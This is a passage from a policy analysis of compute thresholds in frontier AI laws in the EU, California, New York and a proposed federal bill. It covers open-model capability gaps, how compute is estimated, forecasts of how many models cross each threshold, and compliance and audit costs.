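| AISI, July 2026, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

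The two testers use different methods, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the leaders. But a long attempt with V4-Pro cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.5. It is unclear how much the extra attempts would help, because AISI couldn't tell whether the open models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan.

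AISI doesn't give the training compute of these models, but it is probably below 10^26. A developer training on 30 trillion tokens would need a model with about 560 billion active parameters to reach that level. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model in the same family, had 37 billion. Better methods probably can't fully explain the short gap either. If they make training three times more efficient each year, the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of only about 1.7 in six months. If open models match the leading models of six months earlier with a tenth of the compute, distillation and reinforcement learning probably account for much of the remaining reduction.

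An ability that first appears above the threshold may therefore reach models below it within about half a year. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. AISI is more cautious, because its July results don't show whether open models can reproduce the largest recent jumps. If Haigh is right, the threshold still gives defenders a few months' warning, provided that developers report what they find and officials pass it on. But once an open model with the same ability is released, nobody can withdraw it, and its developer may have no duties under any American frontier law.

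### Who counts the operations

Outsiders mostly have to guess at a model's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is anywhere from just above the EU's threshold to the American one. It estimates 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, but calls that figure speculative and thinks the true number is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. That range includes California's threshold, so nobody outside Anthropic could tell from this estimate whether Opus 4 is a frontier model under the state's law.

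Governments depend on developers' own compute figures, and the laws differ on what developers must count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for its main training run, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 10^25 to generate private training text. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 if everything counts. The EU's guidelines count the compute used to generate the text. California's SB 53 counts the original run and later modifications but doesn't mention generating text, so the developer could argue that its total is 9.5 × 10^25, below the law's threshold of 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos read the vetoed SB 1047 as counting fine-tuning only if the original model was already above 10^26.

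Better tools for measuring training compute are still years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Nvidia's H100 chips already count floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to resist tampering by a dishonest owner. Chipmakers would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, which would take another four years to become widespread. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. Developers can also split training among several computing providers, which makes the total harder for any one provider to see.

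Poor measurement mainly adds errors near the threshold, among developers just behind the leaders. These developers are also the most likely to complain that the rules hold them back.

### Whom the errors hurt

The safety case for a compute threshold is weaker if dangerous models fall below it. If an open model trained with less than 10^26 operations could break into hardened networks on its own, supporters could claim only that the threshold catches the first models to reach a dangerous capability. That would still be useful for hacking, where a few months of warning let defenders fix flaws, but less so for biological weapons.

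A miss doesn't show that the law protects incumbents. The developer of a missed model has no frontier duties in California or New York, so it can compete freely with companies that do. That developer is often a challenger, such as DeepSeek or Z.ai, which develops GLM. To prove capture by exclusion, critics would have to show that harmless models from challengers end up above the line and that the resulting costs are heavy enough to hold their developers back.

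If legislators lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, they would cover more of the cheap, capable models that worry the NCSC, but also many harmless ones from smaller companies.

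## How many developers the rules catch, and whether the line moves

Lowering the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would add far fewer companies than models, because a handful of companies train most of the large models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models, from 12 developers, that it believed had taken at least 10^25 operations to train.

| Country | Developers and their number of models | Models above 10^25 | Of those, above 10^26 |
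|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI 8, Google 6, Anthropic 5, Meta 2, xAI 2, Inflection 2, Nvidia 1 | 26 | 2 |
| China | Z.ai 2, ByteDance 1, Huawei 1 | 4 | 0 |
| France | Mistral 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two models above 10^26 were xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate is speculative. Both are closed. At least four of the others are open-weight: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2 and xAI's Grok-2, which xAI released for download after the list appeared. None of the four used enough compute to make its developer a frontier developer in California.

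### Why published counts differ

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, found three models above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The count above 10^26 is lower than a year earlier because CSIS included only models still on the market and probably left out those with the weakest estimates, such as Claude Opus 4.

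The estimates also change. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the American threshold. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's test scores. On models whose compute it knew, this method was off by an average factor of 2.2. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model that took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were below that threshold but couldn't rule out that they were above it. In its wider database, a figure marked "speculative" may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

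Counts also depend on how a separate model is defined. Epoch AI counts all fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B as one model but lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately, even though they are probably built on a model like GPT-4o.

Secrecy is the most serious problem with the public counts above 10^26 operations, which are best treated as minimums. In September 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, from July 2025. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 operations for a newer model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. That is an outsider's guess, but it is hard to believe nobody has passed Grok 4 in over a year of heavy spending.

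### Who also passes the money tests

CSIS concludes that only xAI and OpenAI meet both the compute and the revenue tests for the heavier duties in California and New York. *SB 53 FAQs* named the same two in 2025, when the California bill still set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Two is almost certainly too few now. Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, and training its recent models very probably took more than 10^26 operations. Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test and have enough chips for training runs of that size, but neither has published a figure that shows whether it has passed the compute threshold.

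The companies' own conduct suggests that the rules catch five developers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. California requires a framework only from large frontier developers, so these five probably expect to be covered. The evidence isn't conclusive, because they may have been responding to the EU deadlines, and several had already published frameworks voluntarily.

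If the count of five is right, the $500 million revenue test currently exempts no developer publicly known to have passed 10^26, so the compute threshold alone determines which of the known developers are covered. The revenue test would exempt a well-funded laboratory without sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, if it has trained a model that large, but nobody outside the company knows whether it has.

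The FRONTIER Act's top tier, which covers developers that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, would probably catch much the same group. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that pays for running models for customers, which the bill doesn't count. Even if only half of the spending counted, Anthropic would reach about $10 billion in two quarters at that rate.

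### The forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would cross each threshold. Their method has three steps:

1. They projected the total computing that AI developers would use. Past training runs implied growth of 6.3 times a year, while a separate forecast based on chip supply and data centres implied 3.4. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced about 4.1.
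2. They assumed that 40% of this computing would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments and to running models.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one took 90% of the total, or about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. At an average of 2 × 10^25 each, that is enough for about six models.

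They then drew models at random until the compute for each size ran out, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the median result, with the range containing 90% of results in brackets.

| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models that year within ten times of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
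| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The EU AI Act would not impose duties on developers for all of these models. Some will be sold only in China, and some generate video and may not count as general-purpose. But the forecast also leaves out models that companies make by modifying someone else's.

It also doesn't directly estimate how many developers will be covered. If the ratio of models to developers on Epoch AI's list held, 165 models would mean 60 developers. The real number will probably be much lower, because the leading developers release several large models a year, which adds models to the total without adding developers.

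Kumar and Manning tested their method by running it for 2020 to 2023, and the true counts always fell within the predicted ranges. This test offers limited support because they had fitted the method to data from those same years and the ranges were wide.

The forecast for the 10^25 threshold looks good. Epoch AI had found 33 models by mid-2025, and developers had announced about two a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would have reached 45 by the end of 2025, matching the median forecast, and would reach about 69 by the end of 2026.

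The forecast looks too high for 10^26. The three models CSIS found in May 2026 only just reach the bottom of the range for the end of 2025, and the range for the end of 2026 starts at 12. Part of the shortfall is probably real. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, according to an estimate reported by Transformer. A run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and the company also needed many of its chips to serve customers and run experiments. But secrecy could explain much of the rest. If five companies had each released two models a year above 10^26 since mid-2025, there would be about 15 by the end of 2026, which is within the forecast range.

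Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) based its forecast on the cost of the largest training run instead of the total supply of computing. It reached a similar answer of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its pessimistic scenario and 80 in its optimistic one. It projected more than 200 by 2030. The agreement between the two forecasts is only mildly reassuring, because both depend on Epoch AI's database.

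### A fixed line or one that follows the leaders

A fixed threshold gets easier to cross over time. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could complete more than 20 runs of that size in a month. Twenty runs add up to about 4 × 10^26 operations, so the site could produce a new model above the American threshold of 10^26 roughly every week. Lee expects one Microsoft site to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, enough to cross the threshold more than once a day.

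Kumar and Manning consider an alternative they call a frontier-connected threshold. Every few months, a regulator would identify the largest existing model and cover any new model that used at least a set fraction of its compute. The number of new models covered would stay at around 15 a year if that fraction were a tenth, as their last column shows, or six to eight if it were about a third.

Going by public figures, this rule would currently be stricter than California's, because a tenth of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations is 5 × 10^25. But if the largest training runs keep growing about fivefold a year, the threshold would pass 10^26 within about five months and reach 1.25 × 10^27 after two years. A newcomer that trained its first model with 2 × 10^26 operations in late 2028 would then be a frontier developer under California's fixed rule but far below the relative threshold.

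The relative rule has two drawbacks. A developer's status depends on its rivals' training runs, which they may keep secret, so the regulator would have to obtain those figures and announce the threshold in advance. More seriously, the rule would stop covering dangerous models. On the same assumption, a new model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 would be exempt after about 17 months. Kumar and Manning observe that the choice depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of everyone else. The danger that a model helps someone build a biological weapon surely depends more on the absolute amount.

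An incumbent that wanted to burden its rivals would prefer a fixed threshold to a relative one. Both cover the leaders, but a fixed threshold covers more of their challengers each year, while a relative one covers almost no one else. An incumbent that simply wanted fewer duties would instead ask for a fixed threshold set above its own models. A company's position on the threshold is therefore a useful clue to its motives.

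The choice matters most in Europe, where no revenue test exempts newcomers from the heavier duties. Both models on Epoch AI's list from Mistral, a French challenger to the American companies, passed 10^25. Having more models above the threshold also strains the regulator. If all 165 models in the median forecast for 2028 were on sale in the EU, the AI Office's enforcement unit, with its present staff of 36, would have more than four models per person.

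### Who can change the numbers

None of these laws adjusts its threshold automatically. They differ in who can change it and in which direction.

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | Up or down | When necessary |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, after a state department's advice | Up or down | Yearly advice |
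| New York RAISE Act | The legislature, after the state office's advice | Up or down | Yearly advice from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | The Commerce Department | Up only | Review at least every two years |

In the EU, the Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Under *Article 51* (European Commission), it "shall" do so when necessary for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art", which the law firm Pinsent Masons reads as a legal duty. The article doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. It mentions both better algorithms, which favour a lower threshold, and better hardware, which favours a higher one. The threshold is still 10^25, though the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) gathered outside experts to study the question, and one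 of their six reports is about compute thresholds.

The Commission has less need than other regulators to change its threshold, because it can add a single dangerous model to the top category without doing so. California's bill had given the Attorney General a similar power, to adjust a definition by regulation. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, legislators removed that power and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend updates each year, with the first set due by 1 January 2027, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. New York's office will include recommended changes in its yearly report.

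Relying on advice protects companies from sudden changes and requires legislators to vote publicly on any change, but it is slow. If an open model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations was found to give real help with a pathogen, the European Commission could designate it, while the California and New York legislatures would normally have to pass an amendment first.

The FRONTIER Act would be the most rigid about lowering thresholds, which is the change that matters for safety. The U.S. House of Representatives text lets an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower any of them. But it also requires the Under Secretary to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would usually call for a lower compute threshold. If the first review found that dangerous abilities took far fewer than 10^26 operations, the Under Secretary could not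 lower the compute threshold in response.

An upward-only rule benefits entrants. A review can release them from duties but never impose new ones, and any change would come with at least 180 days' notice. A start-up planning a run of 8 × 10^25 operations would know that only Congress could bring it under the law.

Incumbents benefit as well, because any review could exempt them from the rules. If the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold to 10^27, no model with a public Epoch AI estimate would be covered, including Grok 4. An increase made in error might be hard to undo. A court might let the department repeal its own regulation, but the bill doesn't provide for it. The simplest fix would be to allow both increases and reductions, with a longer notice period for reductions. The spending tests would still protect small companies from the heavier duties.

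Some state legislators have tried to regulate efficient models directly. CSIS describes an earlier version of New York's bill that covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing, a figure it links to DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million. New York dropped the clause, and CSIS thinks legislators probably saw that naming one technique would miss cheap, powerful models made with other techniques. Michigan's H.B. 4668, which has not passed, would avoid that problem by covering any model that cost more than $5 million in computing, whatever the technique, if its developer had spent over $100 million on computing for models in the previous 12 months. The second condition would exempt most start-ups, but also a small laboratory with one very efficient model.

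### Building on someone else's model

Most small AI companies fine-tune open-weight models rather than train large models from scratch, so it matters whether they inherit the original developer's duties.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes that the criteria are indicative, so the third is not a strict limit. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost roughly $18 million at the speed Meta's chips achieved and $2 per chip-hour. An ordinary start-up adapting Llama to answer legal questions would use a tiny fraction of that compute and would not take on the systemic-risk duties.

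Companies that start from small models reach the ratio more easily. The Commission's example, a model with 600 million parameters, took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and a third of that compute would cost only about $60,000. A small firm could therefore become a provider by accident, but it would have only the basic duties, such as describing the training data it added, and only for its own changes.

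American law has no such ratio. New York's Act and California's SB 53 count the original training run and any later fine-tuning that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", a total that Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes as cumulative compute. A compliance guide to SB 53 on the legal website JD Supra tells companies to add up the compute for every model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified". Read broadly, this could catch a five-person firm that downloaded an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it over a weekend, because the resulting model would be above the threshold.

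New York's definition of a frontier developer seems to rule that out. In the New York State Legislature's text, the person who trains the model must also be the one who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. The five-person firm used almost none, since another company paid for the original run. California's definition has the same wording. The Future of Privacy Forum is therefore probably right that neither law applies to small developers, even though the lighter tier has no size test.

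The FRONTIER Act is less clear. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, but doesn't require the entity to have supplied all of that computing power itself. The firm could argue that it did only a small, final part of the training, and a court might well agree, but if it lost it could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Congress could remove the doubt by copying the states' phrase.

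No open-weight model is publicly known to have passed 10^26 operations, so the danger to small firms is theoretical until someone releases one that has. A company starting from Llama 3.1 405B would have to add more than 6 × 10^25 operations of its own to reach the threshold, which would cost about $86 million.

The exemptions for modifiers leave out some harmful changes. Stripping the safeguards from an open model, or training it to find software flaws, can take less than 1% of the original compute, and neither the Commission's ratio nor the state laws would normally place frontier duties on the company that did it. SB 1047 would have partly addressed this by treating a fine-tuned model as covered in its own right if the extra training was large and cost at least $10 million, but it too would have missed harmful modifications that cost less. A threshold low enough to cover those would also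 cover thousands of firms that fine-tune models for customer service, so protection has to depend mainly on the original developer's tests before release. Those tests would need to measure what the model can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards.

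## What compliance costs and whether it keeps newcomers out

Developers face the most demanding requirements for safety tests, reports and audits only after paying for a training run large enough to cross a threshold. If that run costs hundreds of times more than complying with these requirements, the cost of compliance is unlikely to be what keeps a newcomer out. Computing costs are fairly easy to estimate, but most published figures for compliance costs are rough guesses.

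### The price of reaching the threshold

The cost of renting chips for a training run depends on three numbers:

cost = C ÷ (3,600 × s) × p

where C is training compute, s is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second, and p is the hourly price of a chip. The 3,600 turns seconds into hours. At $2 an hour and the speed Meta's H100 chips reached in training Llama 3.1, this gives the earlier figure for 10^26 operations:

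10^26 ÷ (3,600 × 4 × 10^14) × $2 ≈ $139 million

A run of 10^25 operations costs a tenth of that. Two dollars an hour was a fair assumption in 2024 but is too low now. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for mid-October, and Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) gives the list price that the cloud company Nebius has charged since 1 October.

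| H100 price per hour | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (earlier assumption) | $14 million | $139 million |
| $2.74 (completed rentals) | $19 million | $190 million |
| $3.53 (median advertised price) | $25 million | $245 million |
| $4.50 (Nebius list price) | $31 million | $313 million |

Newer chips don't change the cost of a training run much. Nebius charges $8.50 an hour for Nvidia's B200, which is about 2.3 times as fast at the same kind of arithmetic, so a run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $260 million. Training in a less precise number format could cut any of these estimates by about half at best.

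Compute prices mostly rose in 2026, although critics of fixed thresholds expect falling prices to bring ever smaller companies above them. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported that the cost of renting Nvidia's newest generation of chips doubled between February and May, and that the older H100 rose 63% in a single month. Rental contracts for two of the newest chips became 10% cheaper in November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, but Elon Musk said that only blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper, while large blocks with fast connections were getting more expensive. Finishing a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, so a newcomer to the frontier needs the kind of large block that Musk said was rising in price.

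The rental bill also leaves out salaries and failed experiments. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts chips at half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model and research staff at a quarter to a half. At those shares, a project with a $190 million run would cost between $285 million and $380 million in total.

### What the published estimates cover

The most detailed estimate of the cost of complying with the EU's rules is the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that was arguing for stricter rules. It assumed that three legal and operations staff and two well-paid safety researchers would work for three months on a model trained with 10^24 operations, and a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. It then added the cost of an outside evaluation, with an allowance for failing the first attempt, and a fixed sum for documentation.

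| Cost per model | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €981,000 | €1.41 million |
| Share of total investment | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The percentages are tiny partly because The Future Society compared compliance with the cost of buying the hardware and employing the staff for a year, which came to €234 million at 10^25 and about €2 billion at 10^26. A start-up would more likely rent. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model at the EU threshold at tens of millions of euros, which fits the rental figures better. The same compliance work comes to about 6% of a $19 million rental bill, but is still under 1% at 10^26.

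The estimate used San Francisco salaries and a European Parliament draft that was stricter in some respects than the final Act, both of which raise it. But it left out the cost of protecting the model against theft, which may be the most expensive requirement.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats larger estimates that the AI Act could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system, or as much as €400,000 for some types. These estimates cover AI systems, such as a tool for sorting job applications, and not the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The 17% therefore can't be used to estimate the cost of compliance for a $190 million training run.

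The only official US estimate for a rule with a 10^26 threshold comes from the reporting scheme the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department estimated that all companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year complying (Federal Register, 2024). Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided this among 15 companies, the department's maximum, and got 333 hours each. At about $100 an hour, a rate California's economists have used for lawyers, that is $33,000 a year. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours and $100,000 each.

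Three trade groups told the department that its estimate was much too low. The chief executive of a payments company guessed that each developer would spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year, though she doesn't run a frontier laboratory. There is also good reason to distrust the official estimate. Rinehart cites a review in which Congress's auditors examined 200 federal paperwork estimates and found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

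The department also concluded that its rule would not significantly affect small entities, because only well-resourced technology companies could afford so much computing. That was probably true in 2024. But the notice describes a small business as one with at most $47 million in revenue and 1,500 employees. A laboratory with billions from investors and no customers would fit that description.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart asked several language models to read the bill for New York's RAISE Act and estimate the work of complying. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. This is weak evidence, because the models had no records of real compliance work to draw on, and the bill they read included third-party audits, which the final law does not require. Still, Rinehart is a critic of the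 bill, and even the highest estimate is less than a year and a half of one person's time.

Some of the duties cost very little to meet. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* describes the notice of a safety incident as about two sentences long, although finding out what happened will take much more work than writing the notice.

Nobody seems to have published a cost estimate for SB 53, but its requirements give some idea of the cost. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer below the revenue threshold must publish its website and a way to contact it with each model, along with the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A developer that already issues a technical report can include this information there. Large developers must also cover ten topics in their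 safety frameworks, including security and the use of outside evaluators. Legislators removed the bill's most expensive requirement, an independent audit that would have begun in 2030.

### From a published framework to a full-time assessor

Good figures don't exist for most of these duties, so the best available substitute is the range below, which assumes that a company's own staff cost $100 to $400 an hour and outside specialists cost $150 to $400. Rinehart gives market rates of $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants and $395 for some engineers. The hours for the framework are the language models' estimates for RAISE, and the other hours are based on guesses about the size of the team.

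| Duty | Assumed work in a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short report on a new model | 40 to 200 hours | $4,000 to $80,000 |
| Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | 1,070 to 2,810 hours | $107,000 to $1.1 million |
| Compliance audit | 5 people for one to three months | $125,000 to $1 million |
| Assessor retained all year | 5 to 20 people full time | $1.5 million to $16 million |

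A full-year assessor costs roughly ten times as much as either the framework or the audit, so the strength of an objection to compliance costs depends heavily on which requirement it concerns. The FRONTIER Act would require a full-time assessor only for developers that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years. At the top of the range, everything in the table would cost such a company about $18 million, or about 0.5% of its average yearly AI spending. For a developer that just meets the $1 billion test, the framework and audit together would cost at most about $2 million a year, or 0.6%. A compliance bill of $20 million a year would pay for 25 outside specialists working full time at the highest rate, and no duty now in force in California or New York seems to require that much work.

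Security could change these totals, since a team of 20 engineers at $450,000 each would cost $9 million a year. But a company that has spent $190 million on a model would want to stop a competitor from copying it even if no law required it, so only part of that cost is due to regulation.

Fees are harder to predict. New York's large developers will share the running costs of the state office, so the fewer there are, the more each will pay. If the office cost $5 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $1 million, possibly more than it spent on the filings. A newcomer would then benefit the incumbents by lowering their fees.

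The burden looks heaviest, relative to size, for a small European company just above 10^25 operations. No revenue test protects it, and $1 million for evaluations plus even a third of that security team would add more than a fifth to the cost of a $19 million training run. Critics of thresholds who focus on the American figure of 10^26 therefore have a weaker argument than they would against the European one.

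### Who is qualified to assess

A newcomer that can afford an assessment might still find no one to do it. As of December 2026, no organisation is officially qualified, because Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, which would provide for licences, and California has not yet published its criteria for designating verification organizations. In practice, a small group of specialists, such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. The Future Society noted in 2023 that non-profits and academics did most of this work, so their prices were a poor guide to what a commercial market would charge.

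The shortage of auditors is probably confined to judging whether a company's framework is good enough. That work requires people who understand how a model might help with a pathogen or escape its controls, and the developers are competing to hire the same people. Checking whether a company followed its own framework resembles ordinary auditing, and large accounting firms could learn to do it.

If five very large developers each needed 5 to 20 assessors, they would need 25 to 100 full-time specialists in total. That seems achievable within a few years, but not within a few months. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write the licensing rules. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, assessors could subcontract specialised parts of the work while remaining responsible for all of it, so an accounting firm could hire a biosecurity laboratory to do work it couldn't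 do itself.

A shortage of licensed assessors could cost a developer more in penalties than it would pay in fees. A very large developer that failed to retain an assessor could owe up to $1 million a day, so a 90-day wait could in theory cost $90 million, several times the highest fee in the table. A court might well excuse a company that had tried every licensed assessor. The summary of the bill doesn't mention such an excuse, but legislators could easily add one to the bill.

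Amuse on X calls the yearly market report from Congress's auditors "useful and late", because it would describe a shortage after the duty had taken effect. The newsletter favors building capacity first. It also concedes that more competition among assessors could let developers shop around for a lenient one, and it suggests testing assessors' performance periodically.

California has largely followed that order, creating rules for auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Newsom signed two AI laws on 9 September 2026. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said the state could not let the industry "grade its own homework".

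From 1 January 2029, Bauer-Kahan's law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells audits of AI systems' compliance with California law to register with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited work at the same company within the past 12 months. The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier, in which the state designates auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organizations. Neither law requires an AI developer to buy an audit (Mondaq, 2026).

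The rule about former employees is sensible, but it will shrink an already small pool, because people who can judge a frontier laboratory have often just left one. SB 813 partly makes up for this, because the state must accept earlier audits that meet substantially similar requirements, so a company doesn't have to pay twice. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to speed up both laws, and they must publish the criteria for the higher tier by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for opening the register of auditors.

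A voluntary audit can also become hard to refuse. Under SB 813, a company sued over harm from its model can cite an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence that it behaved well. Mondaq already advises investors to check whether a company has been audited. Neither law has a compute threshold, so a start-up far below 10^26 operations could find that its investors want an audit the state does not require.

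### Privacy law, French firms and American banks

Older regulations have had more time than the AI laws to show their effects. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law led about a third of existing apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half.

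Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, visitor counting and similar tools. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for visitors in the EU. Websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, such as Google and Facebook, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers.

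These findings are the strongest evidence for the critics, but they apply poorly to compute thresholds. The GDPR covers a student with one app as well as Google, and an app that earns a few hundred dollars a year can't pay for legal advice. A threshold of 10^26 operations exempts developers that small. The studies are better evidence of what would happen under a law that covered every AI developer, or every business that uses AI.

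French labour law is closer in design, because many of its duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that firms clustered just below 50 employees, with a sharp drop in their number above that size. They estimated that the duties imposed a cost equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. Workers lost the most, large firms lost somewhat less, and small firms gained because they were exempt and their larger competitors were not.

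That pattern suggests that a size threshold helps companies well below it and discourages those about to cross it, which is almost the opposite of protecting incumbents. The discouragement is probably weaker for AI laboratories than for French companies, because a laboratory that stops growing will soon have an outdated model, while a restaurant supplier can stay at 49 employees for decades.

Banking provides evidence on the cost of a regulatory threshold. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision on American banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and other duties at $10 billion. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) estimates the cost of these rules from how many banks kept their assets just under the limits. The estimated cost was substantial, but well below what the banks had reported. AI developers' complaints about compliance costs may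 deserve similar skepticism until someone can measure how developers behave.

In 2018, Congress raised the main asset threshold for stricter bank regulation to $250 billion to relieve medium-sized banks. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, collapsed within days in March 2023. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that looser rules and a gentler approach had made the bank harder to supervise properly. Poor management was the main cause, and nobody can be sure the old threshold would have saved the bank. But the case is a reason for caution about the FRONTIER Act, which would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

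### What has happened so far

No developer appears to have said publicly that it stopped a training run below 10^26 operations, delayed a model or gave up entering the market because of a compute threshold. The nearest cases turn out to have other causes:

- In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its coming image-reading models out of the EU, but its dispute was over privacy law and training data.
- A year later Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, citing "legal uncertainties", as ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported. The code is voluntary and the Act applies with or without a signature, so this was not a withdrawal from the market. Mistral, the French challenger, did sign.
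- Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 because of an export-control letter, which did not depend on training compute.
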